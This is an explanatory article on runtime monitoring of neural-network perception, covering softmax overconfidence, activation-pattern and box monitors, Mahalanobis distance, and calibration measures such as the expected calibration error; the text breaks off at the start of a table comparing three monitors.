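# How far to trust a neural network's decision: runtime monitoring and the meaning of confidence

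## What could it mean to trust one decision of a neural network?

Runtime monitoring means running a second component alongside a neural network, while the network is in use, to judge whether its individual decisions deserve trust. Engineers apply it mostly to machines that depend on cameras and other sensors, such as automated cars, drones and aircraft that land by sight, because the neural networks in these machines can fail without any outward sign. The monitor may give a yes-or-no verdict or a number, usually called confidence. Researchers disagree about what that number means, and a monitor that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

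### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier that reads handwritten digits might receive a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, which it passes through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. A neuron is on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise.

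The last layer has one neuron per class, ten in this case, and it usually omits the ReLU step. Its ten numbers are the scores, and the decision is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then turn the scores into something that looks like a set of probabilities, using the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Language models use the same formula to choose the next piece of text.

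The weights come from training. Developers collect training data, which are inputs paired with the correct answers, and adjust the weights in small steps until the correct class gets the highest score nearly every time. They hold back other labelled examples, the validation data, to test the network on inputs that were not used to adjust its weights, and often a separate test set for a final check. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) trained one network on digits and another on German traffic signs. The digit network classified 99.34% of the training images and 98.81% of the validation images correctly. The traffic sign network classified 99.98% and 96.73% correctly, so it misread about 33 of every thousand validation signs.

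That last figure is an average, so it doesn't show which 33 signs the network will misread. Nobody can look this up in operation, because operating data arrive without labels. Software that controls a boiler is easier to supervise, since a monitor can measure the temperature and compare it with the limit. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that perception offers no such measurement. A pedestrian detector may overlook a person, report one who is not there, mistake a person for a car or get the size wrong, and the car has no independent record of the street that would reveal these errors.

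### Why the softmax value is a poor measure of trust

The softmax output is the obvious candidate for a confidence number because it is available with every decision and has the mathematical form of a probability. But the formula gives it that form whatever the scores are. If three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the leading class 0.67. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 raises that value to 0.95, though the ranking is unchanged. Subtracting 10 from each of the tripled scores leaves it at 0.95, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. An input that fits every class badly can therefore receive the same value as an input that fits one class well.

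Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then ran them on the 10,000 test pictures of Fashion-MNIST, which have the same size and format but show items of clothing. The classifiers could only output one of the ten digits, so every decision was wrong. Yet about 4,000 of the pictures received a probability between 0.95 and 1 for some digit, when a sensible output would have been about 0.1 for each.

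The proportion might have been much lower, or higher, with other unfamiliar material. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan tried only clothing, and for that reason they themselves cite this test as an example of unprincipled data collection. But a single case is enough to refute the claim that a softmax value of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right, whatever the input.

The result is not specific to clothing. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and found an average softmax value of 91% for the winning digit. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences in scores into large differences in output. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed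 that the problem comes from the architecture of ReLU networks. Roughly, along a straight line away from the training data, a ReLU network eventually behaves like a linear function, so the gaps between its scores keep growing and softmax drives the largest value towards 1. Real images can move only a limited distance from the training data because their grey values are bounded, and for such inputs the paper also presents a training method that lowers the confidence considerably.

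Softmax values can still be useful because they rank decisions fairly well, a property known as discrimination, even though their size is misleading. In the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, the digits that the network misread had an average softmax value of 86%, which makes no sense as a probability of being correct. Yet when one picks a correctly read digit and a misread one at random, the correct one has the higher value about 97 times in 100. On a harder collection of colour photographs in 100 classes, that figure was 87.

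A decade later, this problem persists in safety-critical systems. *Temporal Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection via Activation Statistics*, or *TRIM* (2026), starts from the fact that detectors locating objects in three dimensions for automated driving still give wrong answers with high confidence. It adds that when a detector misses an object altogether, there may be no candidate detection and therefore no confidence score.

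### What a runtime monitor does

Since the correct answer is missing, a monitor has to work from indirect signs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) defines a monitor as a component that runs in parallel with the network, leaves the network unmodified, and triggers an alert when it detects a safety concern. The network must stay unmodified so that any certification it already has remains valid and nobody has to retrain it.

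Some monitors check only the input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. It computes four properties of each picture (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the picture if any of them falls at the extremes of the range found in the training pictures. Such a monitor can check a picture before the network runs, but it doesn't account for the particular network it protects, and two networks trained on the same data can fail on different pictures.

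Other monitors record the activations in one or more internal layers and compare them with activations recorded during training. These do depend on the particular network, but their alarms are harder to interpret. As Dario and colleagues observe, an alarm may mean that the input is strange or that the network has processed an ordinary input badly. A monitor can also watch the output, including the softmax values, or check a series of outputs for consistency over time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that flags objects that flicker, since a real car does not vanish in one video frame and return in the next. Consistency checks take time, during which the vehicle keeps moving. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between frames, so it travels more than ten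 metres during a check that needs five frames to notice a problem.

Whatever it watches, the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent and lets the decision pass. It can be wrong by staying silent on a wrong decision or by raising an alarm on a correct one. Two rates describe its performance, one measuring how often it raises an alarm on wrong decisions and the other how often it does so on correct ones.

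- The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions on which it raises an alarm.

A monitor's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, and vice versa. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a catch rate of 100% but makes the system useless, and one that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero but catches nothing. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, which developers can adjust to raise the catch rate if they accept more false alarms.

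An operator would also want to know how often an alarm is justified, which depends on the network's error rate as well as on the monitor's two rates. Suppose a network makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and its monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor raises 240 justified alarms and 485 false ones, so about one alarm in three is justified. Of the 9,275 decisions it lets pass, 60 are wrong, or 0.6%, compared with 3% without a monitor. If the network improves until only 30 decisions in 10,000 are wrong, only about one alarm in 22 from the same monitor is justified.

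### Knowing certainty from outside

*CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the performance of safety-relevant components, criticizes monitors for typically giving only an alarm or no alarm, when a safety argument needs a quantified confidence in the probability of failure. Quantifying that confidence requires defining what it means for a network to be certain about an input. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask how one can know objectively whether a network is certain about a given input, meaning without using the network's own certainty information, which can be overconfident.

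A partial answer is to check that the network classifies a labelled input correctly, then run it on many copies of that input, each altered by a small random amount, and see whether the decision holds. This replaces the network's own confidence score with an observation of its behaviour. Stability alone is not enough, because a digit classifier could read a handbag as an 8 and read every slightly altered copy as an 8 too. The test therefore relies heavily on the correctness check, which needs a label, and labels are missing in operation.

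Researchers have given four broad answers to what a monitor's verdict should mean. The first is that a decision deserves trust if the network's internal state is similar to those it was in when it classified training examples correctly. The second is that confidence is the probability that the decision is correct, so nine in ten decisions with a confidence of 90% should turn out right (this is called calibration). Some researchers think a single probability hides too much, so they divide belief into support for the decision, support against it and a remainder for ignorance. The fourth answer is a claim about all the inputs the monitor accepts, rather than about individual decisions. For instance, the claim may be that the network's error rate on those inputs is below a fixed limit, which developers can then test.

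### When is a definition of confidence scientific?

A definition of confidence should state what a confidence number means, so that two people reading the same number understand it the same way. There should also be a way to measure confidence, and some possible observation that would prove a given confidence statement wrong.

Whether a softmax value can be wrong depends on how it is interpreted. If it is the probability that the decision is correct, one can test it by counting correct answers among decisions with similar values. It fails this test on the 4,000 clothing pictures, where none of the answers were correct. If the value only expresses how much higher the network scores one class than the others, no observation could contradict it, but it also gives an engineer no reason to brake or to carry on.

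Resemblance to the training data has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to define. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took ordinary photographs that a network classified with 93.7% accuracy and brightened them in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but no fact settles at which step the photographs left the distribution. Guérin and colleagues propose that a monitor should instead detect inputs on which the particular network is wrong, whether or not they look unfamiliar. That is clearer for classification, but other tasks need a convention for what counts as wrong. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least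 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Most applications require only 0.5, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 would be correct there but an error in the study.

The hardest requirement to meet is that a claim of confidence can be refuted. If a monitor gives a decision 90% confidence and the decision is wrong, that doesn't refute the claim, because one in ten such decisions should be wrong. Only a group of decisions can count against the number, and somebody has to choose the group. The test also needs correct answers, so developers run it on labelled data, and the result holds in operation only as long as operating data are like those data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka state this assumption when they report how often their monitor's alarms coincide with errors. They doubt that it will hold on the road, because they think real data are highly likely to deviate from any test set, and they conclude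 that a claim about probabilities would be hard to certify. They instead offer a non-probabilistic guarantee that when their monitor reports an activation pattern as new, no correctly classified training example produced that pattern.

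## First view: a decision is supported if the network has been in a similar state before

The guarantee that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka offer is based on a view of trust that starts with the training data. The best evidence of a classifier's competence is how it handled examples whose correct answers were already known. If a new input puts the network into much the same internal state as training examples that it classified correctly, that evidence gives some reason to expect another correct decision. If no such example produced a similar state, the evidence doesn't apply to the decision, even when the softmax value is high.

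This view suits automated driving well. Nobody can list in advance all the unusual things a car will meet, so a monitor that has to learn from examples of them will always lack examples of some. A similarity monitor needs only the training data, and it makes no assumption about how probable any input is. In one illustration from the 2018 paper, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's activation pattern is not among those that cars produced in training, so the monitor raises an alarm. Frequent alarms also suggest that driving conditions have begun to differ from the training data and that the network may need an update.

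The comparison takes place inside the network because pixels are a poor basis for it. Two pictures of the same stop sign, one taken at noon and one at dusk, can differ in every pixel. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, adds that there is no compact way to describe a set of training images by their pixel values. Neurons in late layers are far fewer than pixels and tend to respond to high-level features.

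### How the pattern monitor works

Developers build the monitor after training. They pick a late ReLU layer and run the training data through the network again. For each example, they record a 1 for every neuron in that layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. This string of bits is the example's activation pattern. In the digit network, the monitored layer had 40 neurons, so each pattern was 40 bits long.

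Each class has its own set of patterns, taken only from examples the network classified correctly. A picture of a 4 adds its pattern to the set for 4 if the network classified it as a 4, but adds nothing to any set if the network classified it as a 9. In operation, after the network classifies an input as a 4, the monitor checks whether the input's pattern is in the set for 4 and raises an alarm if it is not.

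Exact matching would be far too strict. Forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion patterns, and 60,000 training pictures can supply only a tiny fraction of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that are close to a stored one, where closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two patterns differ. Developers choose a limit γ, and the accepted set for class $c$ becomes

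$$Z_c^{\gamma} = \{\,p : H(p,q) \le \gamma \ \text{for some}\ q \in Z_c^{0}\,\}$$

where $H$ is the Hamming distance and $Z_c^0$ holds the patterns that training actually produced. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call this set the γ-comfort zone.

Suppose the layer has only three neurons and training produced a single pattern for some class, 001. At γ = 0 the monitor accepts 001 and raises an alarm on the other seven patterns. At γ = 1 it also accepts the patterns that differs from 001 in one position, which are 101, 011 and 000, so it now accepts half of all patterns. At γ = 2 only 110 still raises an alarm, and at γ = 3 nothing does. Real layers have far more possible patterns, and with 40 neurons, a single stored pattern at γ = 2 adds only 820 others. Still, the monitor flags nearly everything if γ is too small and nothing if it is too large. In the traffic sign experiment, the monitor for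 stop signs flagged about a third of the validation images at γ = 0 and fewer than 5% at γ = 3. Developers raise γ step by step on validation data until an alarm is reasonably likely to coincide with a wrong decision.

The monitor stores and searches these sets using binary decision diagrams, which are branching charts that test one bit at a time and end in yes or no, with identical branches merged. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the chart contains. Enlarging a set also takes little computation. Removing the test on the first bit of 001 gives −01, where the dash allows either value, so it covers both 001 and 101. Removing the second bit gives 0−1, and removing the third gives 00−. These three results together form the comfort zone at γ = 1, and repeating the operation on the enlarged set gives γ = 2.

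The diagrams become unmanageable at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitor only the neurons that matter most to the class, which they identify by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each neuron's activation and keeping those for which it is large in absolute value. If the monitored layer comes directly before the output, this derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the class. In the traffic sign network, they kept 21 of the 84 neurons. The derivative is a rough guide, since a neuron with a small weight can still affect the decision if its activation is large. Leaving neurons out also widens the accepted set, because the monitor ignores whatever they do.

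### Ranges instead of on and off

An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. Two groups independently proposed recording the range of each neuron's activation instead. One of the two papers, *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), explains the idea with a small network with two classes and a layer of two neurons. Four training inputs of the first class produce the activations (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Five inputs of the second class produce (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). For the first class, the monitor stores the range 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. For the second class, it stores 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. On a plot with one axis per neuron, each pair of ranges forms a rectangle, so these monitors are called box monitors. The monitor accepts a decision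 if the activations for a new input fall inside the box of the class the network chose.

An on-off monitor built from the same numbers would accept some inputs that the box monitor rejects. Both neurons are on for every input of the first class and for two of the five inputs of the second, so the pattern 11 belongs to both sets. An input with activations (0.9, 0.9) would pass the on-off monitor whichever class the network chose, although both values are far above any seen in training. The box monitor rejects it for either class.

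A box needs only two numbers per neuron, however much training data there is, and it works with activation functions other than ReLU. On the handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues built a box monitor for four layers in 8 seconds, not counting clustering, while the pattern monitor took 48 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons. For a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern monitor ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes, though they monitored all 84 neurons rather than a selected quarter. They also tried balls, which were too coarse because a ball is equally wide in every direction and some neurons vary more than others. Octagons, which also limit sums and differences of pairs of neurons, fit the data more tightly but took 121 seconds to run, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. Boxes in four layers gave more correct alarms and fewer false ones than octagons in a single layer.

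Boxes have their own weakness, which is that they can enclose empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five points: (0.6, 0.2), (1.0, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). A single box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 horizontally and from 0.2 to 1.0 vertically, so it accepts (0.9, 0.9), which is near none of them. Three of the points lie at the upper left and two at the lower right, so two small boxes fit them much better, and both exclude (0.9, 0.9).

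Henzinger and colleagues already grouped the training inputs of each class into clusters and built one box per cluster. Wu and colleagues add a way to measure how much this helps. They divide the single large box into a grid with as many steps per direction as there are points, here five by five, and count the cells that the small boxes touch, here 7 of 25, or 28%. A low percentage means that the large box was mostly empty. More clusters are not always better, though. With one cluster per training example, every box shrinks to a point and nearly every new input raises an alarm, which is another form of the γ problem.

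### Ranges as an assumption in a proof

The second group, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), wanted ranges for a different purpose. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, they tried to prove properties of a network from the car maker Audi, which receives camera images and computes the next point the car should drive to. A typical property is that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. A direct proof would have to cover every possible image. It fails because the network is too large for the available methods and because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels.

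Cheng, Huang and colleagues start the proof at a late layer, so that only the last part of the network needs analysis. A small additional network reads the same late-layer neurons and learns from labelled images to recognise a bend to the right. The proof must then show that no combination of activations in that layer makes the small network report a right-hand bend while the main network steers far left. If the proof covers all possible activations, it nearly always fails, because it includes combinations that no image of a road could produce. They therefore restrict the proof to the range of activations each neuron had in training. If a neuron's recorded activations go from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covers only that range. In operation, a monitor checks that every neuron stays in its range.

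This use of similarity is much more exact than the one in the classifiers. The monitor raises an alarm whenever an image violates the assumption of the proof, which means that the proof doesn't apply to that image. For the Audi network, with data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, the method proved that the network would not suggest steering to the far left on a right-hand bend. It could not prove that the network would never suggest going straight on such a bend, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network itself.

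Plain ranges were often too loose for these proofs, because a single harmful combination in a part of the box with no recorded states makes a proof fail. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the extra limit removes the corners of the box where one is high and the other low.

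The proof also depends on the small network. If that network fails to recognise some right-hand bends, the proof doesn't cover those images, and the guarantee becomes statistical. For some properties there was no usable small network. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late-layer activations, the result was about as good as tossing a coin. They explain that a network discards information its task doesn't require on the way to the output. This matters for every monitor of late layers, because two scenes can differ in something important to the driver and still produce nearly the same activations.

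### Small changes and larger networks

Cheng (2020) found a different problem on a laboratory race track, where a network guided a vehicle by camera. The monitor raised alarms on ordinary scenes because of tiny changes, such as in the lighting during the day. Enlarging the comfort zone is a clumsy remedy because it allows any bit to flip, even bits that no small change in the picture would affect.

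His alternative is to work out in advance how small changes to a training example can affect the monitored neurons. For each example, he considers every version in which no value differs from the original by more than Δ. The values can be pixels or the activations of an earlier layer. Formal verification methods give a lower and an upper bound on each monitored neuron over all these versions. If both bounds are above the on-off threshold, the bit is 1, and if neither is, the bit is 0. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the bit becomes a dash and the monitor accepts both values. For example, if small changes to a training example with the pattern 001 can flip only the third bit, the monitor stores 00−, which adds only the pattern 000. Setting γ = 1 would also have added 101 and 011.

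The construction provably ensures that the monitor raises an alarm only if no training example lies within Δ of the new input. On the race track, the share of pictures that raised an alarm in normal conditions fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten pictures a second, with alarms spread evenly, that means one unnecessary alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which would still be a nuisance if each one made the vehicle brake. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and adds that some monitors with no unnecessary alarms hardly raised any warnings.

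The same paper replaces the single bit per neuron with several. With two bits, three thresholds divide a neuron's activations into four intervals, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. With suitable thresholds, this design can work as either of the older ones, the on-off monitor or the range monitor. But as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out, Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart two activations are. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which have an interval between them, differ in one.

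Modern image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which scan the picture with many small filters and produce a map of activations, called a channel, for each filter. A layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 positions has about 400,000 activations, far too many for a decision diagram. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) keep only the largest value in each channel, which leaves 512 numbers, and set a bit to 1 if its number exceeds a percentile that they choose for the layer. They store the patterns in a plain list instead of a diagram. A graphics processor compares the new pattern with every stored one, and the layer votes for an alarm if the smallest Hamming distance is above a threshold. Several layers can vote.

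This makes the idea practical for large networks, but it weakens the original argument. Olber and colleagues choose the layers, percentiles and threshold using validation data that include out-of-distribution pictures, which the first monitor did not need. The settings may therefore suit those pictures better than whatever turns up in operation.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no output with a count. For each box of the chosen class, the monitor counts the neurons or channels that fall outside their range, and the score is the smallest of these counts. An input that fits inside some box scores 0. An input with a single neuron outside its range scores 1, whereas the older monitor would have rejected it and random noise alike. The older design also used the same activations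 to group training examples and to build the boxes. In fully connected layers, whose neurons receive every activation of the layer before, the new monitor groups the examples by their on-off patterns and then builds the boxes from their full activations. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the 2019 monitor as limited to a single layer, which is not quite fair, since Henzinger and colleagues ran one monitor on each of four layers and accepted an input only if all four monitors did.

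The score measures resemblance more finely and lets developers choose the threshold. A score of 12 means that the new input broke at least 12 limits in every box. The score is not a probability, so developers need labelled data to find out how often decisions with that score are wrong.

### Mahalanobis distance

Researchers in machine learning usually pursue the same goal with statistics. The simplest monitor records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation in training, then computes $z = (a - \mu)/\sigma$ for each new activation $a$. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, 99.7% of them have a $z$ between −3 and 3, so the monitor can raise an alarm when $z$ falls outside that interval.

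Checking neurons one at a time misses the relations between them. The Mahalanobis distance takes these into account:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. Take two neurons with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The activations (2, 2) are at distance 2.1 and look normal, while (2, −2) are at distance 8.9. A single box built from enough data would accept both, because each neuron by itself is within its usual interval.

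This sensitivity depends on the assumption that the activations are Gaussian. In the usual version for classifiers, as Yahiaoui and colleagues describe it, each class has its own mean and all classes share one covariance matrix. Real activations may not fit this model. After ReLU, for example, many are exactly zero and none are negative. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality in place of the three-sigma rule because it holds for any distribution. Under Chebyshev's inequality, up to one value in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with about three in a thousand for a Gaussian, so much of the apparent precision comes from the Gaussian assumption.

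The pattern and box monitors assume nothing about the distribution and enclose all the training data they are given, which makes them sensitive to outliers. One odd example in 60,000 can double the width of a box but would barely move a mean. A third method, k-nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the closest stored examples. It avoids both assuming a distribution and this sensitivity to outliers, but it has to keep the examples, so its storage grows with the data.

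### What an alarm proves

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka can speak of a "sure guarantee" because each class's comfort zone contains the pattern of every correctly classified training example of that class. A pattern outside the zone therefore differs in more than γ positions from all of those patterns. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) accordingly include the monitor in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as the evidence for the period when the network is in use.

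The guarantee is sound, but it covers only whether the pattern is new, not whether the decision is correct. A network can classify an input correctly while producing a pattern it never produced in training, and most of the alarms in the digit experiment were for correct decisions. Whether a pattern counts as new also depends on the developers' choices. In the three-neuron example, 111 is new at γ = 1 and familiar at γ = 2, though the network is the same. A certifier can verify that the monitor meets its definition, but would still need other evidence that the definition identifies dangerous inputs.

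The absence of a warning does not guarantee that the network's decision is correct. Henzinger and colleagues state that a point inside a box may belong to a different class from the examples that formed the box, and they suggest running another detection method in parallel for such cases.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge any of them, then any decision the monitor rejects is wrong. This follows because converged boxes contain every input of their class that the network classifies correctly. But nobody can establish convergence without seeing all those inputs. The researchers simulated it by building the boxes from the test images as well as the training images, which necessarily removed the false alarms on the test images. An operator would like an alarm to prove that the decision is wrong, but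 in practice it can prove only novelty.

### Training examples that the network gets wrong

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) raise a more basic objection to relying on resemblance to training data. Suppose a monitor measures uncertainty as the distance from a new input to the nearest training input. If the input was itself in the training data, the distance is zero, so the monitor reports no uncertainty even if the network gets that input wrong. The digit network misread about 400 of its 60,000 training pictures, and this monitor would treat all of them as safe.

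Rueß and Burton mention the pattern monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka as an alternative, but don't discuss whether the objection applies to it. The monitor partly avoids the objection because it stores patterns only from examples the network classified correctly. If the network classified a training picture of a 4 as a 9, the monitor did not add the picture's pattern to the set for 9. When the same picture comes up in operation, the monitor will raise an alarm unless other examples have put that pattern, or one close to it, into the set.

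That exception is large. In the digit network the class scores come directly from the monitored layer, so a picture that the network classifies as a 9 has activations that favour 9, and these may well resemble the activations of real nines. Enlarging the comfort zone makes the problem worse. Suppose that in the three-neuron layer a correctly classified example produced 001 and a misclassified one produced 011. At γ = 0 the monitor flags the misclassified example, but at γ = 1 the comfort zone around 001 includes 011, so the monitor misses an error that the developers knew about when they built it.

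Some later monitors don't use even the partial answer of excluding misread training examples. Olber and colleagues store the patterns of all training examples, so a misread training picture is at distance zero from its own stored pattern and the objection applies in full. Yahiaoui and colleagues make excluding misread examples optional. Henzinger and colleagues exclude them and report that this helped their monitor miss fewer errors.

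Wu and colleagues also use the network's errors, building one set of boxes from the examples it classified correctly and another from those it got wrong. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in the first set, marks one that falls in both as uncertain, and rejects everything else. In a box version of the example above, it would mark the misread input as uncertain instead of letting it pass unnoticed. Developers can also learn from a large overlap between the two sets that the network's internal states do not separate its right decisions from its wrong ones, at least at that level of detail.

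*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool built on a similar principle. The tool extracts rules from several layers about which neuron activations go with correct classifications and which go with incorrect ones. At run time it counts how many rules of each kind the input satisfies and reports the kind with the higher count, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

Both methods need errors to learn from, and a well-trained network makes few on its training data. The network in the 2018 experiment misread only about eight of the 39,209 training images in the standard collection of German traffic signs, which cover 43 classes. A network makes more errors on held-out data, but developers who use that data to build the monitor need another labelled set to test it.

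## Second view: confidence is the probability that the decision is correct

A count of violated ranges shows how unusual an input is, but not how often the network decides correctly on such inputs. On the second view, confidence should be that frequency. If a monitor gives 1,000 decisions a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of them should be correct.

The operator can weigh a frequency against the losses from each kind of mistake. Suppose an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 and acting on a wrong decision has a loss of 99. If a decision is wrong with probability $q$, the average loss from stopping is $1-q$, because the stop is unnecessary only when the decision was correct, and the average loss from driving on is $99q$. Stopping has the lower average loss once $q$ exceeds 0.01, so the car should stop whenever the confidence is below 0.99. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities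 as Model Predictions*, makes the same point about weather forecasts. Someone who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this person can also work out in advance the total loss from this policy over many days, though not which days will be wet, since calibration concerns only how many.

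### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{decision correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and the probability is taken over all the inputs the network receives. This definition concerns only the class the network chose. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from full calibration, which requires the predicted probabilities of all the classes to match observed frequencies.

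Nobody can check the definition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two decisions share a value. Developers therefore sort labelled decisions into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct decisions, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

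Here $n_m$ is the number of decisions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of decisions, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of decisions in bin $m$ that were correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. The following table shows 20 invented decisions.

| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
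| 0.60 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.175, but this value depends on the bins. If we merge the last two rows into one bin, its average confidence is 0.7 and 7 of its 10 decisions are correct, so its gap is zero and the ECE drops to 0.075, though no decision has changed. According to Berta and colleagues, this is one reason why two papers that test the same calibration method can reach opposite conclusions.

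The ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same way. For safety, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) adds a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error, which is the largest amount by which confidence exceeds the true frequency at any level. In the table it is 0.20, from the second row. The third row doesn't count because the network was right more often there than its confidence suggested.

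Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones. On a collection of photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that training is the cause. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in the training of one such network, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those pictures rose because the network's probabilities had become less accurate.

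### A calibrated score can be useless

In the table, 15 of 20 decisions are correct, so a monitor that gives every decision a confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of zero. But it can't help anyone choose which decisions to reject, since any threshold flags either all of them or none. Ruchkin and colleagues call this a way for a monitor to "cheat", so they also report measures of discrimination.

A proper scoring rule measures both properties at once. It assigns a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known, in such a way that stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If a decision has a true chance $q$ of being correct, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is

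$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Exaggeration and excessive caution both raise it.

The average penalty splits in much the same way into a calibration term, which is the squared gap between confidence and frequency, and a refinement term, which is small if the monitor separates the decisions into groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) credits Sanders with introducing this split for the Brier score in 1963 and Bröcker with extending it to proper scores in general in 2009. The table below applies it to three monitors for the same 20 decisions. The first is the one above, and the second always gives 0.75. The third gives 0.9 to ten decisions, nine of them correct, and 0.6 to the other ten, six of them correct.

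| Monitor | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
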